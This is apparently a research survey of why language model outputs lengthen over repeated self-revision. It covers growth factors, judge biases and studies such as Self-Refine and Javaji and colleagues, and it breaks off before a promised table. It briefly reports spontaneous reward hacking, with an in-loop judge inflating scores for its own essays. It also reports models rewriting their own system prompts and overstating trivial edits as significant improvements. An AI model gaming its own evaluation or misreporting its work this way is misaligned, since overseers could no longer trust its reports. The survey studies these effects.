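# Length growth in language model self-refinement

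## What is a self-refinement loop, and how is length growth measured?

Self-refinement is a procedure in which a large language model writes an answer, gets feedback on it (usually from itself) and rewrites it, often several times. The text in the prompt changes between rounds, but the model's weights, the numerical parameters set in training, stay the same. Researchers have tried such loops on essays, code, business plans and mathematical solutions, and they usually measure success by comparing a late version with the first draft. The late version is often longer. Language models used as judges also tend to favour longer answers more than their quality warrants, a tendency called verbosity bias, so a rise in scores across rounds may be partly due to length.

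### The loop in Self-Refine

The method in its usual form goes back to Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *SELF-REFINE*, who ran it on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. They write $\mathcal{M}$ for the model, $x$ for the task input, $y_t$ for the draft after $t$ rounds, and $\|$ for joining pieces of text into one prompt. Round 0 produces the first draft:

$$y_0 = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, x)$$

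Here $p_{\text{gen}}$ is a prompt with a few worked examples of the task. The same model then receives its draft together with a second prompt, $p_{\text{fb}}$, and writes feedback:

$$fb_t = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

The examples in $p_{\text{fb}}$ steer the model toward feedback that proposes a concrete change and points to the phrase or line that needs it. A third prompt asks for the rewrite, and in practice it carries the whole history of drafts and feedback:

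$$y_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

A round is one pass of feedback and rewriting. Before each rewrite, a function $\text{stop}(fb_t, t)$ determines whether the loop ends, based on either a preset round limit or a stopping signal in the feedback, such as a score. Madaan and colleagues generally allowed at most four rounds.

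The self-refinement algorithm does not require a revision to be longer than the draft it replaces. In one example from "Self-Refine", a five-line program adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The feedback is that the program is slow and could use the formula $n(n+1)/2$ instead, and the rewritten program has two lines.

On average, the refined outputs beat one-pass outputs by about 20 percentage points. In mathematics the gain was close to zero (92.9% to 93.1% for GPT-4), largely because the feedback step missed the errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. These results date from the method's beginnings and are weak evidence about present models. *RefineBench* (2025), a benchmark that grades revisions against checklists, tested a later generation that included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of those models chose to stop revising around the third or fourth turn, while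 the best pass score was still below 32%, and models that continued longer did not reliably score higher. Newer models have since surpassed that generation too.

### Design choices that affect length

Loops called self-refinement differ considerably, and some of the differences directly affect how long the output can get.

Self-refinement loops also differ in what the prompt contains, which is probably the easiest difference to overlook. Self-Refine keeps the task description in the prompt in every round. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) removes it after the first turn. Its experiments ran for twelve turns, a first draft plus eleven rounds of revision, and in each revision the model received only its own previous output and a short instruction to improve it. In the task of inventing scientific ideas, the opening prompt asks for an idea of 100 to 200 words, and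 no later prompt repeats that limit. A model that triples its text in the second round therefore breaks no instruction in its current prompt. This set-up measures growth without the original task description, which is reasonable to study but different from growth under a limit that stays in the prompt. *Autoreason* (SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, falls between the two designs. It gives the reviser the task, the current draft and a critique of that draft, but no drafting history.

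Feedback ranges from almost nothing to a detailed review. Javaji and colleagues compared vague instructions ("improve it", "make it better", "refine it") with specific ones, one of which was to elaborate on each step of a mathematical solution. That is a request for length, so growth under it is expected, but growth under "refine it" needs some explanation.

In critique-and-revise, the model first writes out what is wrong with its output and then revises the output to fix it. The feedback may also include numbers. For dialogue replies, Madaan and colleagues had the model rate ten qualities, among them "informative" and "specific", at up to three points each, and included those ratings in the rewriting prompt. They also compared output quality with specific feedback, generic feedback and no feedback. When the task was to reverse the sentiment of a review, the scores were 43.2, 31.2 and 0,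 respectively. When the task was to make code faster, the scores were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 in the same order.

Self-refinement loops also differ in whether they can keep a draft unchanged. Javaji and colleagues asked for a new version at every turn, so theirs could not. Self-Refine can stop early, but for dialogue replies Madaan and colleagues picked the version with the highest feedback score "excluding the initial response", so the first draft could never be chosen. In each pass of SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT's loop, three judges rank the unchanged draft, a revision that answers a critique, and a synthesis of the two. The unchanged draft wins any tie, and the loop ends once that draft has won twice in a row. A loop of this kind can still lengthen a text if the judges keep choosing longer candidates, but each one has to rank above the unchanged draft.

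### How judges rate the outputs

The simplest rating is an absolute score. Javaji and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the outputs of all twelve turns from 1 to 10 on qualities such as originality and feasibility. The judge received the twelve versions together, in order, with an instruction to rate each one independently. The order may still have affected the ratings, and might have biased them toward the last version.

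A win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons that one side wins when a judge looks at two answers to the same task and picks the better one. It depends on how ties are counted. When Madaan and colleagues asked human annotators to compare GPT-4's first and refined dialogue replies, the annotators preferred the refined reply in 54% of cases and the first reply in 16%, and they called the remaining 30% equal. The win rate of the refined replies is 54% if ties count as losses, 69% if each tie counts as half a win, and 77% if ties are excluded. Win rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers treat ties alike.

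When there are more than two versions, judges can rank them, and a Borda count converts the ranks to points. In the final evaluations of *Autoreason*, seven judges ranked the outputs of five methods, giving five points for first place and one for last. One method scored the maximum of 35 on a go-to-market strategy task because all seven judges ranked it first. Each judge gives out 15 points regardless of the texts' quality, so the five totals always add up to 105 and average 21. A Borda score therefore shows only how a method ranked against the others. If all five methods had made the text worse, the least bad would still have scored highest, and the main comparison did not include the unrefined first draft.

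Whichever format a study uses, it matters whether the judge took part in the loop. The in-loop judge is the model whose scores or comments steer the next revision. The final judge rates the outputs afterwards and has no influence on them. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested what happens when in-loop scores are treated as final ratings. One model both revised and judged 23 college application essays over five rounds. It scored each version from 1 to 10 using a written rubric. Human readers with a background in the humanities scored the essays using the same rubric, with three readers per essay, and no reader saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

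When GPT-3.5 was both author and judge, the in-loop judge and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. After revision, the in-loop scores rose far above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. As a control, a second copy of the judge, using the same model and rubric, rated one essay at a time and had no influence on the revisions. Its scores stayed close to the human scores, so the inflation arose inside the loop and not simply from using a language model as judge. The inflation shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the author's and judge's prompts included different amounts of the earlier history. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller from the start.

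The loop works to raise its in-loop score, so a rise in that score is weak evidence of any other improvement. A final judge avoids this problem but can introduce another if the same model also does the writing. In the acronym task of Madaan and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote, criticised and rewrote the acronyms. It also compared the results, choosing the refined acronym in 56.0% of cases and the first one in 30.4%. Although the comparison was a separate step with its own prompt, any preference GPT-4 has when writing, including one for length, may also affect its judging.

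### Growth factor and rate per round

Let $L(t)$ be the length of the output after round $t$. The growth factor divides it by the length of the first draft:

$$G(t) = \frac{L(t)}{L(0)}$$

A value of 1 means no change. The summing program above, cut from five lines to two, has $G(1) = 0.4$. To compare loops that ran for different numbers of rounds, one can ask what constant rate per round would have led to the same total, as with compound interest:

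$$r = G(t)^{1/t} - 1$$

Take an invented answer that starts at 200 words and grows over three rounds.

| Round | Words | Growth factor | Increase over previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 300 | 1.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 390 | 1.95 | 30% |
| 3 | 450 | 2.25 | 15% |

The answer grew by a factor of 2.25 over three rounds. The cube root of 2.25 is about 1.31, so the average growth rate is about 31% a round. But growth slowed each round, as the last column shows, so using 31% to predict round 4 would probably overshoot.

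Real loops can depart much further from a constant rate. In the coding task of Javaji and colleagues, the outputs of Claude Sonnet 4 under "make it better" had a mean growth factor of 44.3 at turn 5 and 43.7 at turn 12. Turn 1 is the first draft, so these are rounds 4 and 11. The equivalent rate is about 158% a round through round 4 but about 41% through round 11, even though the mean growth factor barely changed between them. Reports of a rate per round should therefore include the number of rounds, and preferably the whole curve.

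The method of averaging also matters, because short first drafts can greatly raise the mean growth factor. If one program grows from 10 lines to 100 and another stays at 100, their growth factors are 10 and 1, with a mean of 5.5. But the total number of lines rises only from 110 to 200, a factor of 1.8.

Studies also count length in different units, and growth factors in different units should not be ranked together. Javaji and colleagues counted words for ideas and mathematics and lines for code. Word counts are easy to interpret for prose but awkward for formulas. Tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, determine cost and are the unit for hard caps on output (10,000 per response in Javaji and colleagues' study), but different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Line counts depend heavily on layout. In one example from Self-Refine, a model improving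 readability turned a dense one-line program into five short lines that do the same thing, a growth factor of 5 in lines but only about 3 in characters.

### When length and score rise together

Suppose the invented answer above scored 6 out of 10 as a first draft and 8 after round 3. The two-point difference is the apparent gain, the rise in judged quality before any correction for length. The added 250 words may have supplied facts and reasons that the first draft lacked, in which case the gain is real but required a longer answer. Or they may have repeated the first 200 words less concisely, and the judge rewarded the extra length. Distinguishing these cases requires information beyond the two scores, such as a statistical correction of win rates for length or a comparison between texts of equal length.

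Early work on self-refinement already had this difficulty. Annotators preferred Madaan and colleagues' refined dialogue replies to the first replies by 54% to 16%. When Madaan and colleagues read the refined replies, they found them more engaging and interesting, and "generally more elaborate". The win rate does not show which of those qualities led annotators to prefer them.

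## How much longer do outputs become when a model keeps revising them?

Over a dozen turns of revision, growth in output length ranges from none to more than fortyfold, depending on the task, the model and the instruction. A twelve-turn study by Javaji and colleagues, from September 2025, reports output length for almost every turn. It used 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks: inventing a scientific idea from a keyword (LiveIdeaBench), data-science programming in Python (DS-1000), and competition mathematics with a difficulty rating above 7 out of 10 (Omni-MATH). The study tested four models on all the tasks: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, and two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. All four are now old, and GPT-3.5 was already old at the time, so the figures are probably better evidence about repeated revision than about current models.

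Each task ran under five instructions, three vague and two specific to the domain. The specific instructions for code were to refactor (restructure working code) for speed or readability. Those for mathematics were to elaborate on each step or try an alternative method. The table gives the mean growth factor at the end of the series, measured in lines for code and words for mathematics.

| Model | Code, vague prompts | Code, refactoring prompts | Maths, vague prompts | Maths, "elaborate" | Maths, alternative method |
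|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24–44 | 10–14 | 1.4–3.3 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22–34 | 8–11 | 1.6–3.8 | 37.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4–5 | 2–4 | 1.9–2.3 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2–4 | about 1 | 1.1–1.5 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

Across the twenty combinations of model and prompt in each domain, the median growth factor was about 2 for mathematics and somewhere between 5 and 8 for code, so the largest numbers are not typical. In code, the model mattered more than the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4's outputs grew more under its least expansive prompt than Llama-3.1-8B's did under its most expansive one.

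### Code

Under the prompt "refine it", Claude's programs were on average 44.2 times as long at turn 12 as at turn 1. The increase was about the same under "make it better", but under "improve it" the programs were 24.0 times as long. The first revision under "refine it" added 57% to the length, and each of the next two multiplied it by about two and a half. GPT-OSS-20B's programs grew sooner, reaching six to seven times their original length after one revision under a vague prompt.

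The extra lines did not make the programs work better. Javaji and colleagues ran every version against the benchmark's unit tests, small automatic checks of whether the code does what the task requires. The stronger models had their best pass rates at turn 1, before any feedback, with Claude reaching up to 90%. The rates then fell quickly, often to near zero by turn 4. At that turn, Claude's code under "refine it" was about 11 times its first length, and more than three quarters of its growth was still to come. Pass rates did not recover in the later turns.

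Successive revisions can also get worse while still passing the tests. In one task, Llama-3.1-8B had to draw a set of charts with a tick for every number from 1 to 30 and labels only on the even ones. The first draft passed. Over the next eleven turns, prompted to "make it better", the model stored the labels in advance, moved them around the program, and removed attribute lookups from a loop that did little work. Ten of the twelve versions passed. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge, rated how well the solution's scale suited the problem at 7 out of 10 for the first draft and 2 for the second, and it rated no later version above 2.

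Programs grew less when the instructions were specific, but they still grew. When Claude was asked for speed, its programs ended up about 14 times as long, and the judge's mean rating for suitable scale fell from 9.34 to 2.44. When GPT-OSS-20B was asked for readability, its programs grew about elevenfold, while their readability rating rose slightly, from 8.64 to 9.10. The ratings alone can't show whether the code became more readable, since comments and descriptive names take up space, or whether the judge rates well-commented code highly whatever its size.

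### Ideas

When asked repeatedly to make an idea "more novel and surprising", models lengthened their texts by very different amounts. Llama-3.1-8B's final texts were over 16 times as long as its first ones, an average increase of about 29% per revision. Claude Sonnet 4's were 4.21 times as long, or about 14% per revision. If the first drafts kept to the 100 to 200 words in the opening prompt, Llama's final texts were roughly 1,600 to 3,200 words long and Claude's 420 to 840.

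Most of what Llama wrote in the late turns repeated earlier turns. Javaji and colleagues measured the share of two- and three-word phrases in each version that had not appeared in any earlier turn. For Llama this share was 74% in the first revision, 30% two turns later and 8% at turn 12. By then the meaning of the text, measured by comparing numerical representations of successive versions, was also barely changing. A reviser that keeps every old sentence and adds one excellent paragraph will also score low on the phrase measure, so the 8% figure is good evidence that the last rounds contributed little, but weaker evidence about the value of the whole text.

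Claude's output grew fourfold, and 84% of its phrases were still new at turn 12, but one of its series, on ocean currents, suggests that this growth was not useful. The text in that series was new in every round but had stopped being a scientific proposal by about the third. The first draft proposed swarms of tiny sensors that follow currents and map them in three dimensions. By turn 3 the idea involved quantum-entangled organisms that sense the past and future, and by turn 12 the text described the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. The judge's rating for originality rose from 6 to 9 by the third turn and stayed there, while its rating for feasibility fell from 5 to 1 over the same turns.

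The novelty prompt is part of the cause, because it only asks for surprise, eleven times in a row. When the instruction was to make the idea "more practical and feasible", Claude reached near-perfect ratings for clarity and feasibility by turn 8.

### Mathematics

Mathematics is the domain where growth looks useful. Solutions grew much less than code under vague prompts, and the prompt that lengthened them most was also the one that raised accuracy most. Llama-3.1-8B shows the pattern best:

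| Prompt | Growth factor at turn 12 | Correct answers at turn 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Elaborate on each step | 4.0 | about 82% |
| Make it better | 2.3 | about 44% |
| Improve it | 2.0 | about 34% |
| Refine it | 1.9 | at most 16% |
| Alternative method | 1.3 | at most 22% |

Llama started at 6.9%, averaged over all its prompts. Every row had eleven revisions, so the number of attempts does not explain the differences. A likely explanation is that models work out mathematical results partly by writing down the steps, so telling them to spell out each step makes them do work they had skipped. The extra length would then be the working itself. Making a program 44 times as long when it already passes its tests serves no similar purpose.

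Even under the "elaborate" prompt, length growth alone is a poor predictor of accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B's outputs grew 37.9-fold and 74% of its answers were right, compared with 6.2-fold and 76% for Claude, and fourfold and 82% for Llama. Because the instruction changed along with the length, comparing the prompts cannot show that longer solutions under "refine it" would have been more accurate.

The 37.9 figure is somewhat suspect. GPT-OSS-20B's mean growth factor stayed between 28 and 30 from turn 8 to turn 11, then jumped to 37.9 in the last turn. With 50 tasks, a handful of solutions with very short first drafts could cause a jump of that size. Responses were capped at 10,000 tokens, so a solution that starts at more than about 260 tokens cannot grow 38-fold. Since 260 tokens is very little for a hard competition problem, some first drafts must have been extremely brief, perhaps little more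 than an answer. About 28-fold describes the series better, though the short first drafts inflate that number too.

The accuracy figures may also be unreliable. It is surprising that an 8-billion-parameter model solved 82% of problems this difficult and did better than Claude Sonnet 4. Javaji and colleagues used Gemini to judge whether each final answer matched the reference answer. Checking the same answers with a program or by hand would show whether Gemini graded long solutions too generously. The ranking of the five prompts is more believable than the accuracy figures themselves, because the same grader scored all of them.

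With other prompts, revision could replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In one series using the prompt "improve it", Claude had to find the smallest size at which a certain graph becomes connected. It first answered 15, corrected this to 14 at turn 3, kept that answer for four turns, and then went back to 15 for the remaining six.

### How much of the growth comes from the design

Three features of the experiment affect how far its numbers apply to other loops, and at least two of them probably make the growth look larger.

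The limit of 100 to 200 words applied only to the first draft of each idea, so part of the growth is a return to the length the model would have chosen without a limit. Suppose a model writes 150 words under the limit but would have written 500 without it. If it writes 2,400 words at turn 12, that version is 16 times as long as the actual first draft but only 4.8 times as long as an unrestricted one. Under the same assumptions, Claude's growth would shrink from 4.21-fold to about 1.3-fold. The 500-word figure is hypothetical, because Javaji and colleagues did not test how long first drafts would be without a limit. Llama's outputs would still show clear growth after a correction of this kind, but Claude's might not.

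The missing problem statement matters more for code. The first prompt contained the problem and, where there was one, the surrounding code that the solution had to fit into. Later prompts left these out, so the model could not check what the program was for, which variable names the tests expected, or how long the solution should be. It could always add error handling, options and usage examples, and nothing in the prompt would show that they were unnecessary. The omission also makes a broken interface more likely. Both failures in the charting task were programming errors unrelated to how the chart was labeled. One program called a function that it no longer defined, and the other contained a text string that was never closed.

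So the fall in pass rates partly results from hiding the task, and it should be smaller in a loop that keeps the task in the prompt, as Self-Refine does. It is unclear how much smaller, because the study did not run the experiment with the problem left in. The 44-fold figure is best read as an example of what can happen when a capable model has to improve a program without being told its purpose. People sometimes use models this way, pasting in code and asking the model to make it better, but most engineered loops do not.

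The third feature is the wording of the vague prompts, which differs between the body of the paper and its appendix. The prompt in the body is "This code can be better. Improve it." The one in the appendix, listed under a heading for the exact strings, is "This code is good, improve it." The first version tells the model that the code is lacking, so the model is partly responding to criticism when it adds material. If the models received the second version, their outputs grew 40-fold or more even though the prompt praised the draft, which would suggest a stronger tendency to expand. The models more likely received the appendix version.

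Small differences in wording among the three vague prompts can change the results considerably. Claude's growth factor was about twice as large under "make it better" as under "improve it", both in code (43.7 against 24.0) and in mathematics (3.3 against 1.7). GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite pattern in mathematics (1.6 against 2.9). There is no obvious reason for these differences and no consistent direction to correct for, so it seems reasonable to treat any single growth factor from a vague prompt as uncertain by about a factor of two.

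### Newer models and other kinds of loop

Growth also appears, but more slowly, in loops where the instruction stays in place and the model can stop at any round. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. In each round, the model read its current prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that no further change was needed. Most runs allowed up to 20 versions. The comparison with Javaji and colleagues is loose because the models revised a set of instructions rather than an answer to a user, but the models are newer and the series are longer.

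When asked to make a better version of itself, GPT-5.1 wrote about 800 words in its first version and 2,400 in its twentieth, an increase of about 6% per revision. When asked to make itself happier, it went from about 400 words to between 900 and 2,800, and the longest of those runs grew about 11% per revision. One Grok-4 run grew from a single 78-word sentence to 212 words by version 18, also about 6% per revision. In the same experiment, the prompts of GPT-4o and two Claude models stayed roughly the same length.

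The additions did little good where Stroganov checked them. He took test questions that the models had used during their runs and generated a fresh answer to each under the older prompt and under the newer one. Each model, working under the older prompt, then compared its own answers without knowing which prompt had produced which. A preference counted only if it held with the answers in both orders. GPT-5.1 preferred the older prompt's answer in 8 comparisons and the newer prompt's in 3, with 7 undecided. It tended to favour the older prompt's answers because they were more concise and concrete. Grok-4 preferred each prompt's answer in 4 comparisons, with 12 undecided. Some of Grok-4's revisions only added a phrase such as "health literacy" to a list of values, which it then described as "a genuine step forward".

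The eleven decided comparisons, eight losses and three wins, are a small sample. If the two prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the time. Two of the losses came from comparing the first version with no system prompt, so they don't reflect growth across rounds. Excluding them leaves six losses and three wins. These results give reason to doubt that tripling the prompt's length helped GPT-5.1, but they are too few to show that it did harm.

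In conversation, answers can lengthen even when the user never asks for an improvement. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) had a simulated user reveal a task piece by piece, and the model often attempted an answer before it had all the pieces. Its final answers were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the same task given in a single message. Each turn brings new information, so this is not self-refinement. But unlike Javaji and colleagues' study, this one controls for the requirements. Both answers respond to the same complete set, so the requirements cannot explain the difference in length. Laban and colleagues attribute it to early attempts in which the model fills gaps with wrong guesses that later attempts build on. If they are right, a first draft written with too little information may be one source of added length whenever a model repeatedly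 revises its own text.

For coding agents, which write and run code over many steps, the growth is harder to interpret because part of it is requested. In one project from *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, or about 30% per checkpoint. Its cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code, rose from 13 to 92. Programs normally get longer when they have to do more, so the 6.3-fold growth alone doesn't show waste. But some of the added code was redundant. The function accepts seven command-line options, each of which a user can write in two ways, and Opus 4.7 handled both ways separately for all seven when one shared helper function would have covered them.

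That function was picked to illustrate the problem, but verbosity rose in most of the SlopCodeBench series, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of model-written code. Explicit instructions about code quality made the programs less verbose at the start but did not change how fast they got worse. If that holds for other loops, a good instruction in the first prompt would shorten the first draft without slowing the growth that follows.

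Revision does not always add length, even over many rounds. In *Think Twice* (2025), QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, gave shorter responses as it answered the same mathematics problems again. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), Wu, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 revise 50 scientific abstracts ten times, with a prompt that asked for conciseness each time. Both the wording and the length settled within the first few rounds.

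## What makes a revision longer, and when does length level off or fall?

Every revision adds some words and removes others, and the text grows only if the revision adds more than it removes. A loop can therefore rewrite a text heavily without lengthening it, and two models that add the same amount per round can produce texts of very different lengths if one deletes much more than the other.

### Additions minus deletions

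Let $L(t)$ be the length in words after round $t$. Suppose each round removes a fixed share $d$ of the text and adds a fixed number of words $a$:

$$L(t+1) = (1-d)\,L(t) + a$$

This equation is an illustration with invented numbers, not a fit to data. The length stops changing when the words removed, $dL$, equal the words added, $a$. That happens at

$$L^* = \frac{a}{d}$$

If a reviser adds 120 words and removes 10% of the text each round, the length approaches 1,200 words. If it removes 40% instead, the length approaches 300. Each round multiplies the gap between the current length and this limit, $L^*$, by $1-d$, where $d$ is the fraction removed. Halving the gap therefore takes six or seven rounds in the first case and fewer than two in the second.

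The model may also add text in proportion to the draft's length, for instance by expanding every paragraph a little. If it adds a share $g$ each round, $L(t+1) = (1-d+g)\,L(t)$. When $g$ is larger than $d$, the length compounds without limit. The table shows three revisers that start from a 200-word draft.

| Round | Adds 120 words, removes 10% | Adds 120 words, removes 40% | Adds 30% of length, removes 10% |
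|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 300 | 240 | 240 |
| 3 | 471 | 278 | 346 |
| 5 | 610 | 292 | 498 |
| 10 | 851 | 299 | 1,238 |
| 20 | 1,078 | 300 | 7,668 |

Growth that levels off and growth that continues look alike at first. The text that grows by a constant percentage each round is shorter than the one that levels off near 1,200 words until round 8. Self-Refine usually ran for at most four rounds, too few to tell whether growth would have levelled off.

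When a reviser adds the same number of words each round, the starting length also affects whether the draft grows or shrinks. A reviser that adds 120 words and removes 40% of the existing text each round will cut an 800-word draft to 600, 480 and then 408 words, but will lengthen a 200-word draft. The same effect could lengthen the artificially short first drafts in the idea task of Javaji and colleagues.

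*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) looked for resting points of this kind, called attractors, in chains where each model rewrites the text it receives and passes it on. The attractors were weaker for length than for toxicity and depended on the instruction and the model, so language models probably don't move toward any single length.

In real loops, $a$ and $d$ vary. The growth of Claude Sonnet 4's programs sped up before it levelled off, and neither version of the equation produces that curve.

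### Why models add material

SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT attribute part of the growth to critique prompts. They argue that a model told to find problems will almost always report some, even in a good document, and that the reviser then adds text to fix them. This doesn't hold for every task, since ChatGPT rarely found fault with the mathematics solutions in Self-Refine. But searching for gaps can add material. In *GIER* (2025), a model looks for gaps in its own answer and revises the answer to close them. On questions about privacy policies, the answers included more of the relevant sentences after each of five rounds, but the share of included sentences that were relevant fell steadily, so the answers must have contained more sentences overall.

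The useful additions ran out quickly. In a search for evidence for scientific claims, the same method raised the share of relevant evidence found by 8.3%, 5.4% and 1.7% in the first three rounds, then by 0.1%, and in the fifth round the share fell by 0.9%. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found an even earlier limit on a question-answering benchmark, where nearly all the information that revision added about the correct answer came in the first of up to five passes. This was true whether the model revised its own answer, another answer sampled from the same model, or a different model's answer. If the model has to produce a new version after that point, it can do little except rephrase, repeat itself or change the subject.

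The lack of an option to leave the draft alone is therefore a plausible second cause. Models can turn down changes when the format allows it. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) gave four mid-range models drafts that broke an instruction, each with one small fix that a program had confirmed as correct. The models accepted about 85% of the fixes to their own drafts. In an earlier pilot with two models, each draft came with several near-identical fixes, and the models accepted only about 44%. In roughly half of the rejections, the stated reason was that another edit had already solved the problem. Those models filtered out redundant changes when they could judge each edit separately. However, the pilot covered only 35 fixes to 11 drafts, and accepting a small edit is much easier than deciding whether to rewrite a whole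 document.

Giving a loop the option to keep a draft unchanged does not make it stop quickly. In SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT's loop, where the unchanged draft is a candidate in every pass, five writing tasks took between 10 and 28 passes to finish. The two that ended at about 1,250 and 1,280 words took 12 and 10 passes, and the three that ended between 1,800 and 2,380 words took 15 to 28. More passes may have added more text, or larger tasks may have needed both more passes and more text.

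A third possible cause is the loss of a length instruction after the first draft. Javaji and colleagues' idea task cannot test this because no condition kept the instruction. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), which describes a system for generating brand content, uses a suitable design. It compares revisions of the same text in response to the same user feedback, with and without access to the original task and brand information. To explain growth over many rounds, such a comparison would need a word limit in the original task and a word count after every revision.

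### The wording of the request

Prompt wording has the most direct evidence of any cause of length growth. In Javaji and colleagues' study, swapping near-synonyms in the prompt changed growth by about a factor of two when the task, model and number of rounds stayed the same.

Stroganov also varied the request when he had models rewrite their own system prompts, and in some runs he gave no goal. The models chose to stop in 15 of 18 runs with no goal, 9 of 18 when asked to become happier and 7 of 18 when asked to become better. The effect of the wording differed between models. GPT-5.1 stopped after three to five versions in all three runs without a goal, but it never stopped when asked to become happier, and its prompts grew longest in those runs. Grok-4 stopped when asked to become happier but not when asked to become better.

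One explanation for the effect of "improve" is a general preference for adding over removing, which psychologists have found in people. *More is More* (Santagata and De Nobili, 2024) tested language models for this preference. When asked to improve summaries, Mistral 7B made them longer in 59% to 75% of cases, but GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to shorten them. Results on puzzles did not predict this difference, so they are poor evidence of how a model will revise text. Asked to make two Lego towers equal in height, Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a brick in all 1,000 answers, whereas Llama 3.1 70B removed one in 98%. The models were also told to imagine being a regular person in a scientific study, which may have encouraged them to imitate a human habit.

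### Extra words under uncertainty

Models may also write more when they are unsure of the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call this verbosity compensation. They define it as giving an answer that could be shorter without losing information, despite an instruction to be concise. They tested 14 models on five sets of questions whose correct answers had at most three words, and counted any answer of more than three tokens as verbose. Between 15% and 50% of GPT-4o's answers were verbose, depending on the question set. The extra words included repetition of the question, unrequested detail and lists of candidate answers. One model answered "It is very large" when asked for the size of a dataset, where the correct answer was 3029.

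Verbose answers were also less accurate. Averaged over models and question sets, they contained about 12 percentage points less of the correct answer than concise ones. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty in four models and found that it rose with answer length. They suggest that this begins with the first token. When uncertainty is high, probability is spread more evenly across tokens instead of being concentrated on one informative token. The model may then start with a safe word that carries little information and cannot end the sentence, so more words have to follow.

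This mechanism is reasonable, but the evidence is a correlation, and difficult questions could cause both the uncertainty and the length. The evidence also comes from single, very short answers. For uncertainty to explain growth across rounds, the model would have to stay unsure and keep adding material without removing what it wrote earlier. For example, it could add another candidate answer in each round. A test would compare growth on questions the model answers confidently with growth on questions where it is unsure.

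### Abstracts that stopped changing

In a study by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 revised 50 machine-learning abstracts ten times each, and the text settled because the model almost stopped editing. All 50 abstracts settled, meaning that for two revisions in a row the edit distance was below 2% and the word count changed by less than 3%. Edit distance, the study's main measure, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one version into the next, divided by the length of the longer version.

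Wu and colleagues use word counts only for this check and do not report average lengths. Their edit distances still put a limit on growth, because two texts cannot differ in length by more than the edit distance between them. With decoding at temperature 0, the first revision had an average edit distance of 5.9%, so it changed the length by at most about 6%. For revisions at the default temperature, Wu and colleagues fitted the curve

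$$\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923t} + 0.0070$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the average edit distance at step $t$. Added over ten revisions, this comes to about 0.17. Even if every edit had been an insertion, the average abstract would have ended less than a fifth longer than it began. The true change was probably much smaller, since editing an abstract mostly means replacing words, and it could have been in either direction.

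Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at 0 the model always takes the most probable one. Lowering the temperature from the default to 0 made the editing stop sooner and more completely, but length was stable at both settings. The abstracts settled after an average of 1.4 revisions at temperature 0 and 2.4 at the default. The tenth revision left 92% of them unchanged at temperature 0, compared with 56% at the default. Four abstracts changed in the last revision at temperature 0 even though all 50 had come back unchanged at least once, so the decoding was not perfectly deterministic. If it had been, an abstract that came back unchanged once would have stayed the same in every later round, because the next prompt would have been identical.

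The prompt probably mattered more. Its instructions were to be concise, add no new information, remove nothing important, and keep any sentence that was already optimal. The starting texts were published abstracts, which presumably needed little work. Any of these factors could have kept the length steady, and the study did not vary them separately.

A Gemini model that judged ten of the series gave the final versions a perfect 5 for conciseness, up from 3.9 for the originals and 4.2 after one revision. This is weak evidence that the abstracts got shorter. Most of them barely changed after the first revision, so it is unclear why the score kept rising.

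### System prompts that kept changing

GPT-4o's system prompts also reached a stable length, but their wording kept changing, whereas the abstracts settled because additions and deletions both fell to almost nothing. In Stroganov's longest run, of 101 versions, the prompt grew over the first ten or so and then stayed mostly between 200 and 300 words. About 30% of its distinct words were new in each version. If that is roughly the share of the text replaced, a 250-word prompt lost and gained about 75 words a round, which would make $d = 0.3$ and $a = 75$ in the equation above.

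The replacements did not improve GPT-4o's answers in any way it could detect. Between versions 49 and 50, it kept the same eight sections and swapped adjectives, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced", but called the change a significant improvement. In all 20 blind comparisons between successive prompts, its preference flipped when the answers switched order.

The table compares the six models. Vocabulary overlap is the number of distinct words that two successive prompts share, divided by the number that appear in either. The lengths are for the last prompt in each of the three runs where each model had to make itself happier.

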